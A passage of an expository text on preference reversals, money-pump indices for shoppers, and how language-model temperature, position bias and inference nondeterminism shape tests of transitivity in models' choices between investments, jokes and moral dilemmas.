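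Compulsory trades can profit from noise as well as from real preference cycles. Suppose someone thinks two bets are each worth 385 points, chooses between them by coin toss, and prices each with a separate error that has a standard deviation of 50 points. The two prices will differ by 56 points on average, and half the time the person will choose the bet they priced lower. An experimenter who holds them to their answers makes an average of 28 points a round, although they have no preference cycle. A bookmaker who has to make new offers can't do this, because the earlier errors don't carry over to the next offer.

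Later experiments showed that people need little teaching to avoid the pump. Loomes and colleagues report that Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that explaining the pump with a made-up example also worked, with no real losses. In the 2003 experiment, people became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier bet. People in the 2007 experiment also tended to lower their prices for other long shots, in tasks that involved no pump.

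Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can infer much from this about ordinary markets, where the only transparent money pumps are confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves against those with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep. Such rules prevent the losses without changing people's preferences.

### Do markets teach people what they prefer?

Loomes and colleagues used repeated auctions to find out whether experience makes people consistent when nobody is exploiting them. Earlier experiments had often used auctions in which the second-lowest asking price became the market price. If sellers drift towards the prices they see, their asking prices fall in these auctions, and the price of a long shot has further to fall. Preference reversals would then decline even if nobody had learned what they prefer. Loomes and colleagues avoided this by setting the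 market price at the middle of the offers.

Their 175 students traded in groups of five or seven. The riskier bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the safer one an 81% chance of £4, so the average payouts were £3.42 and £3.24. Each auction ran six times, and at the end the students chose between the two bets. The table compares that choice with the prices each student named in the first and last rounds.

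| | Standard reversals, round 1 | Standard reversals, round 6 | Opposite reversals, round 1 | Opposite reversals, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

Six rounds of trading made the students no more consistent. Their selling prices contradicted their choices 59 times in round 1 and 61 times in round 6. At first they also demanded much more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, but this gap shrank with practice. By the sixth round it was no longer statistically significant in the market prices.

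Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a little market experience removed the usual reversals, but more of it produced the opposite pattern, in which people chose the riskier bet and priced the safer one higher. This seemed to happen because people lowered their bids after a bad result. They found little sign of the drift towards market prices that had worried Loomes and colleagues.

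People who were discovering what they really wanted would have stopped adjusting their prices once those prices agreed with their choices. These participants kept adjusting, which suggests that they were reacting to losses. A bookmaker could keep taking their money by reversing the cycle, selling them the safer bet, swapping it for the riskier one and then buying the riskier one back.

### Can noise explain the reversals?

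Lichtenstein and Slovic had considered noise in 1971. In their model, a share q of people prefer the safer bet. People choose the wrong bet with probability r, and their prices put the bets in the wrong order with probability s. If the errors are independent, the two kinds of reversal have these probabilities:

standard reversal: q(1 − r)s + (1 − q)r(1 − s)

opposite reversal: qr(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − r)s

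When r and s are equal, both formulas reduce to r(1 − r), whatever people prefer. This kind of noise can therefore produce lopsided reversals only if people make more errors in one task than in the other.

Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, give a formula for finding q from the results. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safer bet in both tasks, and d the share that favour the riskier bet in both. Let b be the share of standard reversals and c the share of opposite ones. Then

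q(1 − q) = (ad − bc)/((a + d) − (b + c))

In the 1971 experiment with imaginary payoffs and selling prices, a was 8.5%, b 42.5%, c 3.1% and d 46.0%, which makes the right-hand side 0.29. But q(1 − q) cannot exceed 0.25, so no values of q, r and s reproduce these results. The mismatch is also too large to be due to chance.

Grether and Plott's results with real money do fit the model. They imply that 12% of people preferred the safer bet, and that 32% of choices and 8% of price rankings were errors. *Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2010) re-examined the existing experiments and found that when people were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers, a model of stable preferences with errors fitted the combined results as well as any model could.

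In 2013 the same team found that the model could fit without payment. It failed when the gambles were purely hypothetical, but when the experimenters played them out without paying anyone for the results, it fitted the data to within chance variation. The total reversal rate was almost the same, at 41% for hypothetical gambles and 39% for those played out. But when the gambles were played out, reversals fell from 51% to 41% among people who chose the safer bet and rose from 21% to 36% among those who chose the riskier one. Berg and colleagues suggest that seeing the results lets people keep score.

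Fitting the data "as well as any model could" is weak evidence for the model, because it has three adjustable quantities and only three independent numbers to explain, since the four shares of answers must add up to 100%. Braga points out in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that the usual test of fit can handle at most two adjustable quantities. The estimates are also strange, because they imply that about a third of choices were errors but fewer than a tenth of price rankings were, whereas the student in the interview had no doubts about his choice and was willing to adjust his price for A.

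Another test is to give people a stronger preference and see whether they contradict themselves less, as a noise model would predict. Berg and colleagues did this by turning points into chances of winning a prize, on a scale that rewarded either caution or risk-taking. With payment, rewarding caution cut the reversal rate to 16%, but rewarding risk-taking left it at 37%, about the same as a scale that rewarded neither.

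Noise in prices need not be symmetrical, either. Braga considers a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. If people who aren't concentrating name any price between zero and the prize with equal probability, they price the riskier bet higher 87.5% of the time because its prize is larger. Careless pricing would therefore produce many standard reversals and few opposite ones, even among people with stable preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic's model excludes this possibility by using a single error rate s for everyone.

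Braga also tried a mixture of rankings, drawing a new one for each price and each choice. Some mixtures reproduce the lopsided reversals, but he finds them hard to justify. These mixtures also can't explain the more even pattern that appeared in some experiments after repetition and feedback, which would need a different mixture.

Instead of asking for a price in money, Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, gave people cash and asked what chance of winning a prize they would need before they would give up the cash. Reversals became less common, and a model of noisy choice could account for the ones that remained. The most plausible explanation so far seems to be that asking for a price in money raises the prices people put on long shots, and noise causes the other reversals. Collins and James warn against treating consistency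 as rationality, because in their data more error-prone behaviour sometimes went with fewer reversals.

Response times don't establish whether noise or bias causes these reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took significantly longer over choices that they later contradicted with their prices. As with the lottery cycles, slow choices suggest noise. But a fixed upward bias in the price of long shots would also cause reversals mainly when the options are close in value, because a small change in price is then enough to change their order.

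Which explanation is right matters to a bookmaker because a bias will still be there at the next offer, unless the person has learned from the last one, while a random error probably won't recur.

### The money pump index

Shopping records show what else a household could have bought. If it buys one basket when another would have cost less, economists infer that it prefers the one it bought. If it later buys the other basket when the first is cheaper, its inferred preferences form a cycle. This violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of whether someone shops as if maximising a fixed utility. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures how serious a violation is by how much money a trader could make from it.

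*Revealed preference with optimal transport* gives a simple example, illustrated here with coffee and cereal. In week 1, coffee costs $1 a packet and cereal costs $2. In week 2, the prices are swapped.

| | Household buys | It pays | The other week's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 coffee, 2 cereals | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | 2 coffees, 1 cereal | $5 | $4 |

A trader who knows this in advance and already has a little stock buys the baskets in the opposite order. He pays $4 for two coffees and one cereal in week 1, and $4 for one coffee and two cereals in week 2. Each week he sells the household the basket it wants at that week's shop prices. Over the two weeks he takes in $10, spends $8 and ends with the stock he started with. The index is his profit divided by the household's spending, 2/10 or 20%.

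For a cycle of n purchases, with prices pₖ and baskets xₖ, the general formula is

index = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

where the basket after the last one is the first, and pₖ·xₖ is the cost of basket xₖ at prices pₖ.

The student Lichtenstein traded with could see his points disappearing, but the household pays this trader the same as it would have paid in the shop. The $2 is what the household could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order. Echenique and colleagues call their trader a fictional character and take no position on whether real traders exploit such shoppers.

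### Six per cent of the grocery bill

They applied the index to the purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They combined the 104 weeks into 26 four-week periods, partly so that stocking up wouldn't look like inconsistency. Of the 494 households, 396 violated the axiom at least once. The violations were mostly small, with an average index of about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213. The index tended to be higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households.

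Even this may not be a sign of irrational shopping. The records gave shelf prices, but some households used coupons and paid less. If a household shopped rationally at the prices it really paid, and an extra dollar was worth the same to it in each period, the pump would make nothing at those prices, and any profit in the record would come from errors in the price data. Echenique and colleagues used the spread of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, as the size of these errors and found that the errors could explain every violation. The test favors this conclusion by design, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before about 5% of the violations became significant.

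If the violations do come from coupons, the trader's profit vanishes too, since a household with a coupon won't pay him the shelf price.

Changing tastes can also cause a violation without a mistake, as they did for Jim's adviser. Echenique and colleagues looked for this in purchases of ice cream, which people eat mostly in summer. The average index was 1.52% when they compared summer with winter and 2.16% when they compared winter with spring, so the seasons didn't seem to matter.

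The number of households with violations is hard to interpret, because fewer violations don't necessarily mean more rational shopping. Echenique and colleagues simulated the households dividing their actual spending among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated the axiom, about a hundredth of the number among the real households.

### Counting every cycle

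With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that calculating the exact average over all cycles belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates this average from random samples of cycles, chosen so that the other cycles can be built from them. For the same 396 households, the estimates are close to the original results, so leaving out longer cycles made little difference.

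Kader also gives an example in which a shopper makes three purchases. The purchases form two cycles of two (with indices of 25% and 12.5%) and one cycle of all three (20%). The indices average 19.2%, but a trader couldn't collect on every cycle because the cycles share purchases. Kader notes that another 2026 paper, by Caradonna, deals with this overlap by counting only independent cycles.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* avoids double counting by calculating the most a trader could have made from the whole record if he bought each basket once, in the best possible order. This total is at least as large as the profit from any single cycle. It also includes savings that the original index leaves out, because a household can satisfy the axiom and still have bought its baskets in an expensive order.

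### What the trader can expect next time

An index of 20% doesn't mean the trader will make 20% in future. Suppose coffee and cereal keep swapping prices every week, and every shopper buys one of the same two baskets. The basket with more of the cheaper good costs $4 and the other costs $5. The table shows three shoppers who differ only in how often they buy the $5 basket.

| How often the shopper buys the expensive basket | Chance of a violation in two weeks | Index if there is one | Trader's average profit over the next two weeks |
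|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 100% | 20% | $2.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 25% | 20% | $1.00 |
| One week in ten, at random | 1% | 20% | $0.20 |

All three can produce the same record and the same index. But the trader will make only 20 cents over the next two weeks from the shopper who slips one week in ten, or 2.4% of what the shopper spends. A handling cost of 10 cents a week would wipe out that profit, much as the cost of making offers did for the bookmaker and the noisy trader.

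A longer record is more likely to contain a violation. Over 26 weeks, this shopper has a 56% chance of slipping at least once in each kind of week, which is enough for a violation. Every offending pair of weeks still has an index of 20%, because the index leaves out pairs without a violation. The 6% for the supermarket households is also an average over violations, so it isn't a forecast of what a trader could take from their monthly bills.

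Selecting the households with the worst records makes the overestimate larger, since they are likely to have had worse luck than average. The index can be too low for other households. Three quarters of the shoppers who choose at random show no violation in two weeks, yet the trader can expect to make $1 from each of them over the next two weeks.

The trader doesn't need to know when a shopper will slip. He can buy the $4 basket every week and sell the shopper whichever basket they want. A slip leaves him with one packet too many of one good and one too few of the other, but slips in the two kinds of week balance out over time. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* proves a general version of this. If prices and purchases keep following the same probabilities, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs makes as much per period in the long run as one who can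 foresee every purchase.

So random slips can be a steady source of income, although a smaller one than the index suggests. This result depends on the probabilities staying the same. The same paper discusses shoppers who act on out-of-date prices. If coffee and cereal swap prices every week, a shopper who goes by last week's prices buys the expensive basket every time, and the trader earns $2 a fortnight. If the prices then stop changing, last week's prices are correct and the profit disappears, even though the shopper has learned nothing.

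## A language model choosing investments with one word: temperature as the size of the noise

Researchers who study gamblers and shoppers have to infer the noise from the choices. With many language models, they can read the numbers behind each choice and set the size of the noise themselves. Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this access in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* to study twelve models that chose between investments by answering with a single letter.

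### How a model picks its answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model divides each logit by a number called the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

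zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities. If the model gives weight only to the answers "A" and "B", the formula becomes the noisy trader's logistic rule, with logits as the utilities and T as the noise scale. Buchanan and Foster prove that, for the whole vocabulary, softmax sampling gives the same probabilities as adding an independent random error to each logit and taking the token with the highest total, where the errors are drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) and multiplied by T. Economists know this as McFadden's conditional logit model. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) warns that the word "logit" is confusing because it refers to the choice model in economics and the raw score in machine learning.

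*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern software for running language models adds Gumbel errors and picks the largest total, because graphics chips do this more efficiently than the alternatives. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) made this faster with a method that never calculates the probabilities. So random utility, which is a theory about what happens in people's heads, is a description of the code that runs these models.

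Temperature is measured in logits, though, and the amount of return that one logit represents varies between models. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one percentage point of expected return corresponds to 1.48 logits for Google's Gemma 4 and 0.04 for the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1. At a temperature of 1, the noise scale is therefore about 0.7 percentage points of return for Gemma and 26 for Llama. If one portfolio is worth a percentage point more than another, Gemma will choose it 81% of the time and Llama 51%, ignoring any effect of the order in which the prompt lists them.

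### One prompt or three

Within a single prompt each option has one logit, so the options form a ranking and can't cycle. But a test of transitivity takes three prompts, one for each pair, and the model computes new logits for each. We can call the portfolios X, Y and Z to distinguish them from the labels "A" and "B". With a single ranking and independent noise, the logit gap between X and Z would equal the gap between X and Y plus the gap between Y and Z, but the softmax formula doesn't require this across separate prompts.

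The gaps could each be 0.4, favouring X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Every answer would follow the logistic rule exactly, but the model would still have a majority cycle. The equivalence therefore can't show that a model is consistent, so Buchanan and Foster had to test for consistency.

### Twelve models, 170 portfolios

They described two portfolios in each prompt by expected return (from 2% to 18%) and standard deviation (from 10% to 55%), asked for "A" or "B" only, and ended with "I choose Option". The temperature was 1. For the seven models with public weights, they read the logits. They asked each question in the transitivity test 25 times for the four private models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave answers without probabilities. The fifth private model, Google's Gemini, gave probabilities. They asked about every pair in both orders.

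The table shows three of their scores, each with a maximum of 1. (The numbers in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters.)

| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
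| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

The transitivity score looks at triples in which the first two comparisons point the same way, such as X over Y and Y over Z, and gives the share in which the third comparison agrees, here X over Z. A coin-flipper would score about 0.5, so all twelve models are far from random. But some of the comparisons were easy, because in a third of the pairs one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The seven open models never preferred the worse portfolio in those pairs.

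Buchanan and Foster compared the open models' logits without sampling any tokens, so these models' failures are not sampling noise. Under that wording, about 4% of the scored triples for the smaller Qwen 3 were real majority cycles. The scores changed with the wording, and ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across the open models under two other versions of the prompt. Ministral fell from 0.994 to 0.893 when the prompt used a compact table, and the larger Llama lost its perfect score under both versions.

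Claude 4.5 Haiku's 0.857 is harder to interpret because it is based on only 50 sampled answers per pair. If a model chooses X over Y 55% of the time in both orders, about a fifth of 50-answer samples will favour Y. The published formula also counts a tie on the third pair as a failure. Some of Haiku's failures may therefore not be cycles, although three other private models with the same number of answers per pair had no failures.

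The second score comes from offering the same portfolio under both labels. A model that ignored the labels would choose each label half the time and score 1. Llama's score of 0.836 corresponds to choosing one label about 58% of the time, and Qwen's score of 0.014 corresponds to choosing one label 99.3% of the time. Nine of the twelve models score below 0.1.

For the third score, Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk. Under Luce's rule, this does not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. GPT-4o's score of 0.301 corresponds to those odds changing by a factor of 5.6, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of 15. The rule still holds within each prompt, but the longer prompt produces new logits for the original portfolios.

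### Correcting for position

The labels and the order of the options can produce cycles by themselves. Suppose the content of portfolio X gives it an advantage of d logits over portfolio Y, and whichever portfolio comes first, as option A, gets a bonus of b logits. The logit gap between "A" and "B" is d + b when X is option A and −d + b when the portfolios swap places. Half the difference between these gaps is d, which removes the bonus. Buchanan and Foster applied this correction to every pair before they scored transitivity.

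A researcher who used only one order for each pair could find a cycle that isn't there or miss one that is. The table shows what happens at very low temperature if the first option gets a bonus of 2 logits.

| Advantage from content, in logits | Pairs as listed | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y 0.5, Y over Z 0.5, X over Z 1 | X–Y, Y–Z, Z–X | X, Y, Z (a cycle) |
| The same | X–Y, Y–Z, X–Z | X, Y, X (no cycle) |
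| X over Y 0.5, Y over Z 0.5, Z over X 0.5 | X–Y, Y–Z, X–Z | X, Y, X (no cycle) |

The model in the first two rows has a proper ranking, but the first row shows a cycle. The third row shows a proper ranking, although the model there has a cycle.

Choosing the order at random for each question doesn't fully solve the problem either. At a temperature of 1, the model in the first row would choose X over Y 55% of the time, compared with 62% if it had no position bias. As the temperature falls to zero, the bonus decides every answer, so the model always picks the portfolio that comes first. Each portfolio then wins half the time, and a quarter of single passes contain a cycle, just as if the model were flipping a coin, even though it has a consistent ranking.

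The correction is exact only if content and position have separate effects that add up. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves the same for longer menus, where each option takes every position in turn, and describes the additive model as an approximation. Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that the approximation is rough. The larger Qwen's bias averages 1.4 logits across ordinary pairs, but its score on identical portfolios implies a bias of more than 7. The correction allows the bonus to vary from pair to pair, as long as it stays the same when the two options swap places. If the bonus changes with the swap, the corrected gap is still the average of X's advantage over the two orders, which seems a reasonable definition of what the model prefers.

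The appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper shows that position bias can decide choices between portfolios that differ. This contradicts their statement at one point that the bias has no economic consequences because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. They counted how often the seven open models chose the same position in both orders, which means position rather than content decided the answer. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded more return for more risk, and in 42% of those between portfolios of equal estimated value. Position also decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%, in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between pieces of writing.

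Removing the position bias doesn't necessarily remove the cycles. Buchanan and Foster retrained the smaller Llama to follow a chosen attitude to risk and to treat the two positions alike. One retrained version scored 0.987 on identical portfolios, but its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958, as five of 120 triples formed cycles.

### What temperature does to the frequencies

When a prompt has two possible answers, dividing the logits by the temperature T divides the gap between them by T. If the odds of X over Y are r at a temperature of 1, they are r^(1/T) at temperature T. A model that chooses X 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 2.25, so the model chooses X 69% of the time. Doubling the temperature instead lowers the share from 60% to 55%.

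Odds above 1 stay above 1 at any temperature, so the favoured option never changes. Temperature also doesn't change which of two choice probabilities is larger, because at any given temperature the probability of choosing an option rises with its logit lead over the other. Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity depend only on comparing the probabilities with 1/2 and with each other. So if the choices satisfy any of these conditions at one temperature, they satisfy it at every temperature above zero.

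The triangle inequality is different because it adds probabilities. The table follows a model with a majority cycle. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 60% of the time. For comparison, the last column shows a model with a fixed ranking, in which neighbouring options are one logit apart.

| Temperature | Each choice in the cycle | Sum of the three (limit 2) | Single passes with a cycle | The same, for the fixed ranking |
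|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.551 | 1.65 | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.80 | 28.0% | 12.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 2.08 | 36.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 2.95 | 95.0% | almost none |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 100% | none |

At a temperature of 1, the cyclical model passes the triangle test, as Jim's adviser does. Lowering the temperature below about 0.585 leaves the logits unchanged but raises the probability of each choice in the cycle above 2/3, so no mixture of rankings fits.

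With people, choice frequencies alone can't separate rotating rankings from a cycle blurred by mistakes, but with a model a researcher can turn the noise down. If the cycles disappear, they came from sampling, and if they become more common, they are in the logits. At high temperatures the two models become hard to tell apart, because both approach the coin-flipper's 25%. (What a bookmaker could earn also changes with temperature, but not always in the same direction as the number of cycles.)

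A model that passes the triangle test at one temperature may therefore fail it at another. Every probability approaches 1/2 as the temperature rises, so any model passes if it is hot enough. Bob's adviser would pass at a temperature of 2, where his probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60, which a mixture of rankings can reproduce. At a temperature of 0.1 he would still fail, but his choices would follow a single ranking almost every time, so the sure profit from selling Bob the three tickets would shrink from 10 cents to about 0.02 cents.

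Temperature also affects the scores for identical portfolios and for adding a worse option, because both depend on how uneven the probabilities are. The smaller Llama's score of 0.836 on identical portfolios would fall to about 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1 if its bias were the same for every portfolio. It scores well at a temperature of 1 partly because its logit gaps are small in general.

### Several routes to the same answer

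These results assume that only one token represents each answer. Llama's vocabulary has seven tokens that read as the letter A and eight that read as B, counting lower case and extra spaces, so Buchanan and Foster had to add up their probabilities. Suppose a model gives 40% to one spelling of "A" and 30% each to two spellings of "B". At a temperature of 1, it answers "B" 60% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, which is "A". In this case, temperature does move the probability of "B" across 1/2, and it could create or remove a majority cycle.

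The same can happen when a model reasons before it answers. Many lines of reasoning might lead to "B", while the most likely one leads to "A". The answer depends on hundreds of earlier draws, so its overall probability no longer follows the logistic rule, even though each token's probability does.

Buchanan and Foster told four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and this didn't remove their position bias. The models' choices became more decisive, but the bias grew by more. Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that being option A affected the smaller Llama's choices about as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of return without reasoning, and about 14 with it. For Qwen, the bias changed direction. These results may not hold for stronger models with extensive training in reasoning.

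### Hidden logits and altered noise

If a provider hides the logits, a researcher can infer only the ratio of the logit gap to the temperature from the model's choices. A model with weak preferences at a low temperature therefore looks the same as one with strong preferences at a high temperature. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes these cases by estimating how sensitive a model's choices are to value and then examining how the estimate changes with the sampling temperature. Under the single-token rule, halving the temperature should double the estimated sensitivity.

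A lower temperature makes the direction of a weak preference easier to find. If a model chooses X 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, a majority vote over 25 answers will be wrong about 15% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, a single answer is wrong less than 2% of the time. But nearly all the answers at that temperature are the same, so it is hard to tell from a sample how strong the preference is.

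Providers may also cut unlikely tokens before sampling. A common method, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of p. Buchanan and Foster set p to 1, which keeps every token, because with tokens cut the choices would no longer follow the logistic rule. With a fixed ranking of X, then Y, then Z, and neighbouring options one logit apart, the model chooses X over Z 88% of the time, so top-p with p at 0.85 removes Z from that choice. The cycle X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X becomes impossible, but its reverse still appears in 7.2% of single passes. A researcher who assumed logistic noise could mistake this asymmetry for a cyclical preference.

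Fixing the random seed to make results repeatable can produce extra cycles. If the software reuses the same Gumbel errors for each prompt, the errors are no longer independent, and they are attached to the labels rather than the portfolios. An error that favours "A" then helps X when the pair is X–Y, Y when it is Y–Z and Z when it is Z–X. With the pairs in that order, the share of single passes with a cycle rises from 12.7% to 39%, although the ranking is unchanged and the model has no position bias.

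### Variation at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit, the same prompt can get different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the different answers to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and it changes the order of the additions.

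The AI company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company made the order of the additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the software ran more slowly.

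A one-word answer has only one chance to change, and it seems to change only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choice of next token when an input ran alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, and in all 62 the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. At a temperature of 1, a model choosing between two options that close would pick the better one at most 51.2% of the time. In a similar test, a less precise number format made the rounding errors eight times as large and increased the number of changes to 320.

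So a model with a fixed ranking could occasionally show a cycle at temperature zero, but only if all three portfolios were nearly tied. Rounding matters at higher temperatures too. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models repeatedly and found that rounding noticeably shifted token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but had much less effect on those close to 0 or 1. A model's choice probabilities can therefore change slightly with server load, even if the prompt and temperature stay the same.

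## Language models judging jokes and moral dilemmas: one noisy ranking or several

The investments in the last section differed only in return and risk. Researchers also ask language models to choose between jokes, moral wrongs and states of the world, which have no obvious common measure. The models' answers vary, and as with people, this may be because a model has one ranking and makes random errors, or because it has several rankings. A bookmaker would earn little from small errors, but could keep collecting fees from a model that kept switching rankings, even if the model never made an error.

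### One utility scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and its own spread σ:

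p(x,y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It gives a 50% chance of choosing either outcome when their average utilities are equal, and an 84% chance of choosing the one with the higher average when the averages are one standard deviation of the utility difference apart. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of them. They fitted the model to a first batch of answers, then chose new pairs whose estimated average utilities were close and whose outcomes had been in few comparisons.

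Mazeika and colleagues measured cycles by drawing triples of outcomes at random. The chance of a cycle was lower for models that scored higher on a standard exam-style benchmark, and below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for more capable models. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

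These results mostly show which option wins, not how often it wins. Mazeika and colleagues converted the probabilities into winners before scoring the predictions, so a high score suggests a majority ranking but is little evidence about the kind of noise around it. Most random triples are also easy to order. Under the logistic rule, a chooser whose neighbouring options lie three s apart produces a cycle in only about 0.4% of single passes, but the same chooser can be very noisy when options are close.

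### Fifty jokes and fifty cities

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines how often each option wins when seven open models choose between pairs. The models had four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment on human judgments about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

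Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity by measuring, for each triple, how far p(A,C) fell short of the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), and then averaging the shortfalls. Sampling error produces some shortfall even if the condition holds. To estimate how much, they assumed that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their average win rates and never falls as the gap widens. They fitted a curve under this assumption and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers.

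The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. This was also true when each wording and order was analysed separately, so mixing wordings or orders can't be the whole explanation. But the size of the gap varied widely. In a typical wording and order, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the moral task, 1.2 points for GPT-OSS on jokes, and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on cities.

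The simulation also assumes more than the strong condition does. Suppose a chooser follows the logistic rule with s equal to 1 when comparing ten items. Four have utilities of 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the other six are at 0.5. The item at 6 has an average win rate 17 points higher than the item at 3, and beats it 95% of the time. The item at 1 has an average win rate 22 points higher than the item at 0, but beats it only 73% of the time. No curve of the required kind fits both pairs, although this chooser has a single ranking with equal, independent noise. It isn't clear how much this affects the test, but large departures like OLMo's are more convincing than tiny ones.

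### Noise that depends on the pair

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and conclude that no single ranking can explain their results. But a random utility model is guaranteed to satisfy it only if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every item. Unequal spreads alone can break it. Suppose A has an average utility of 1, B and C both have 0, and the spreads are 0.5 for A and B and 2 for C. The formula from *Utility Engineering* then gives 92% for A over B, 50% for B over C and 69% for A over C, but strong transitivity requires at least 92% for A over C.

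Chawla and colleagues name that model as one of their targets. However, a failure of the strong condition isn't evidence against it, though it is evidence against the version in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fixes every spread at 1.

In the moderate utility model that He and Natenzon study, the noise can depend on the pair as well as on the item. The Moral Machine items, each a type of person crossing with or against the signal, seem likely to produce this kind of noise. A language model might easily choose between an executive crossing on red and one crossing on green, yet hesitate between either of them and an old woman. He and Natenzon also cite female túngara frogs, which preferred mating call B to A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity but is consistent with one ranking in which some pairs of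 calls are harder to compare.

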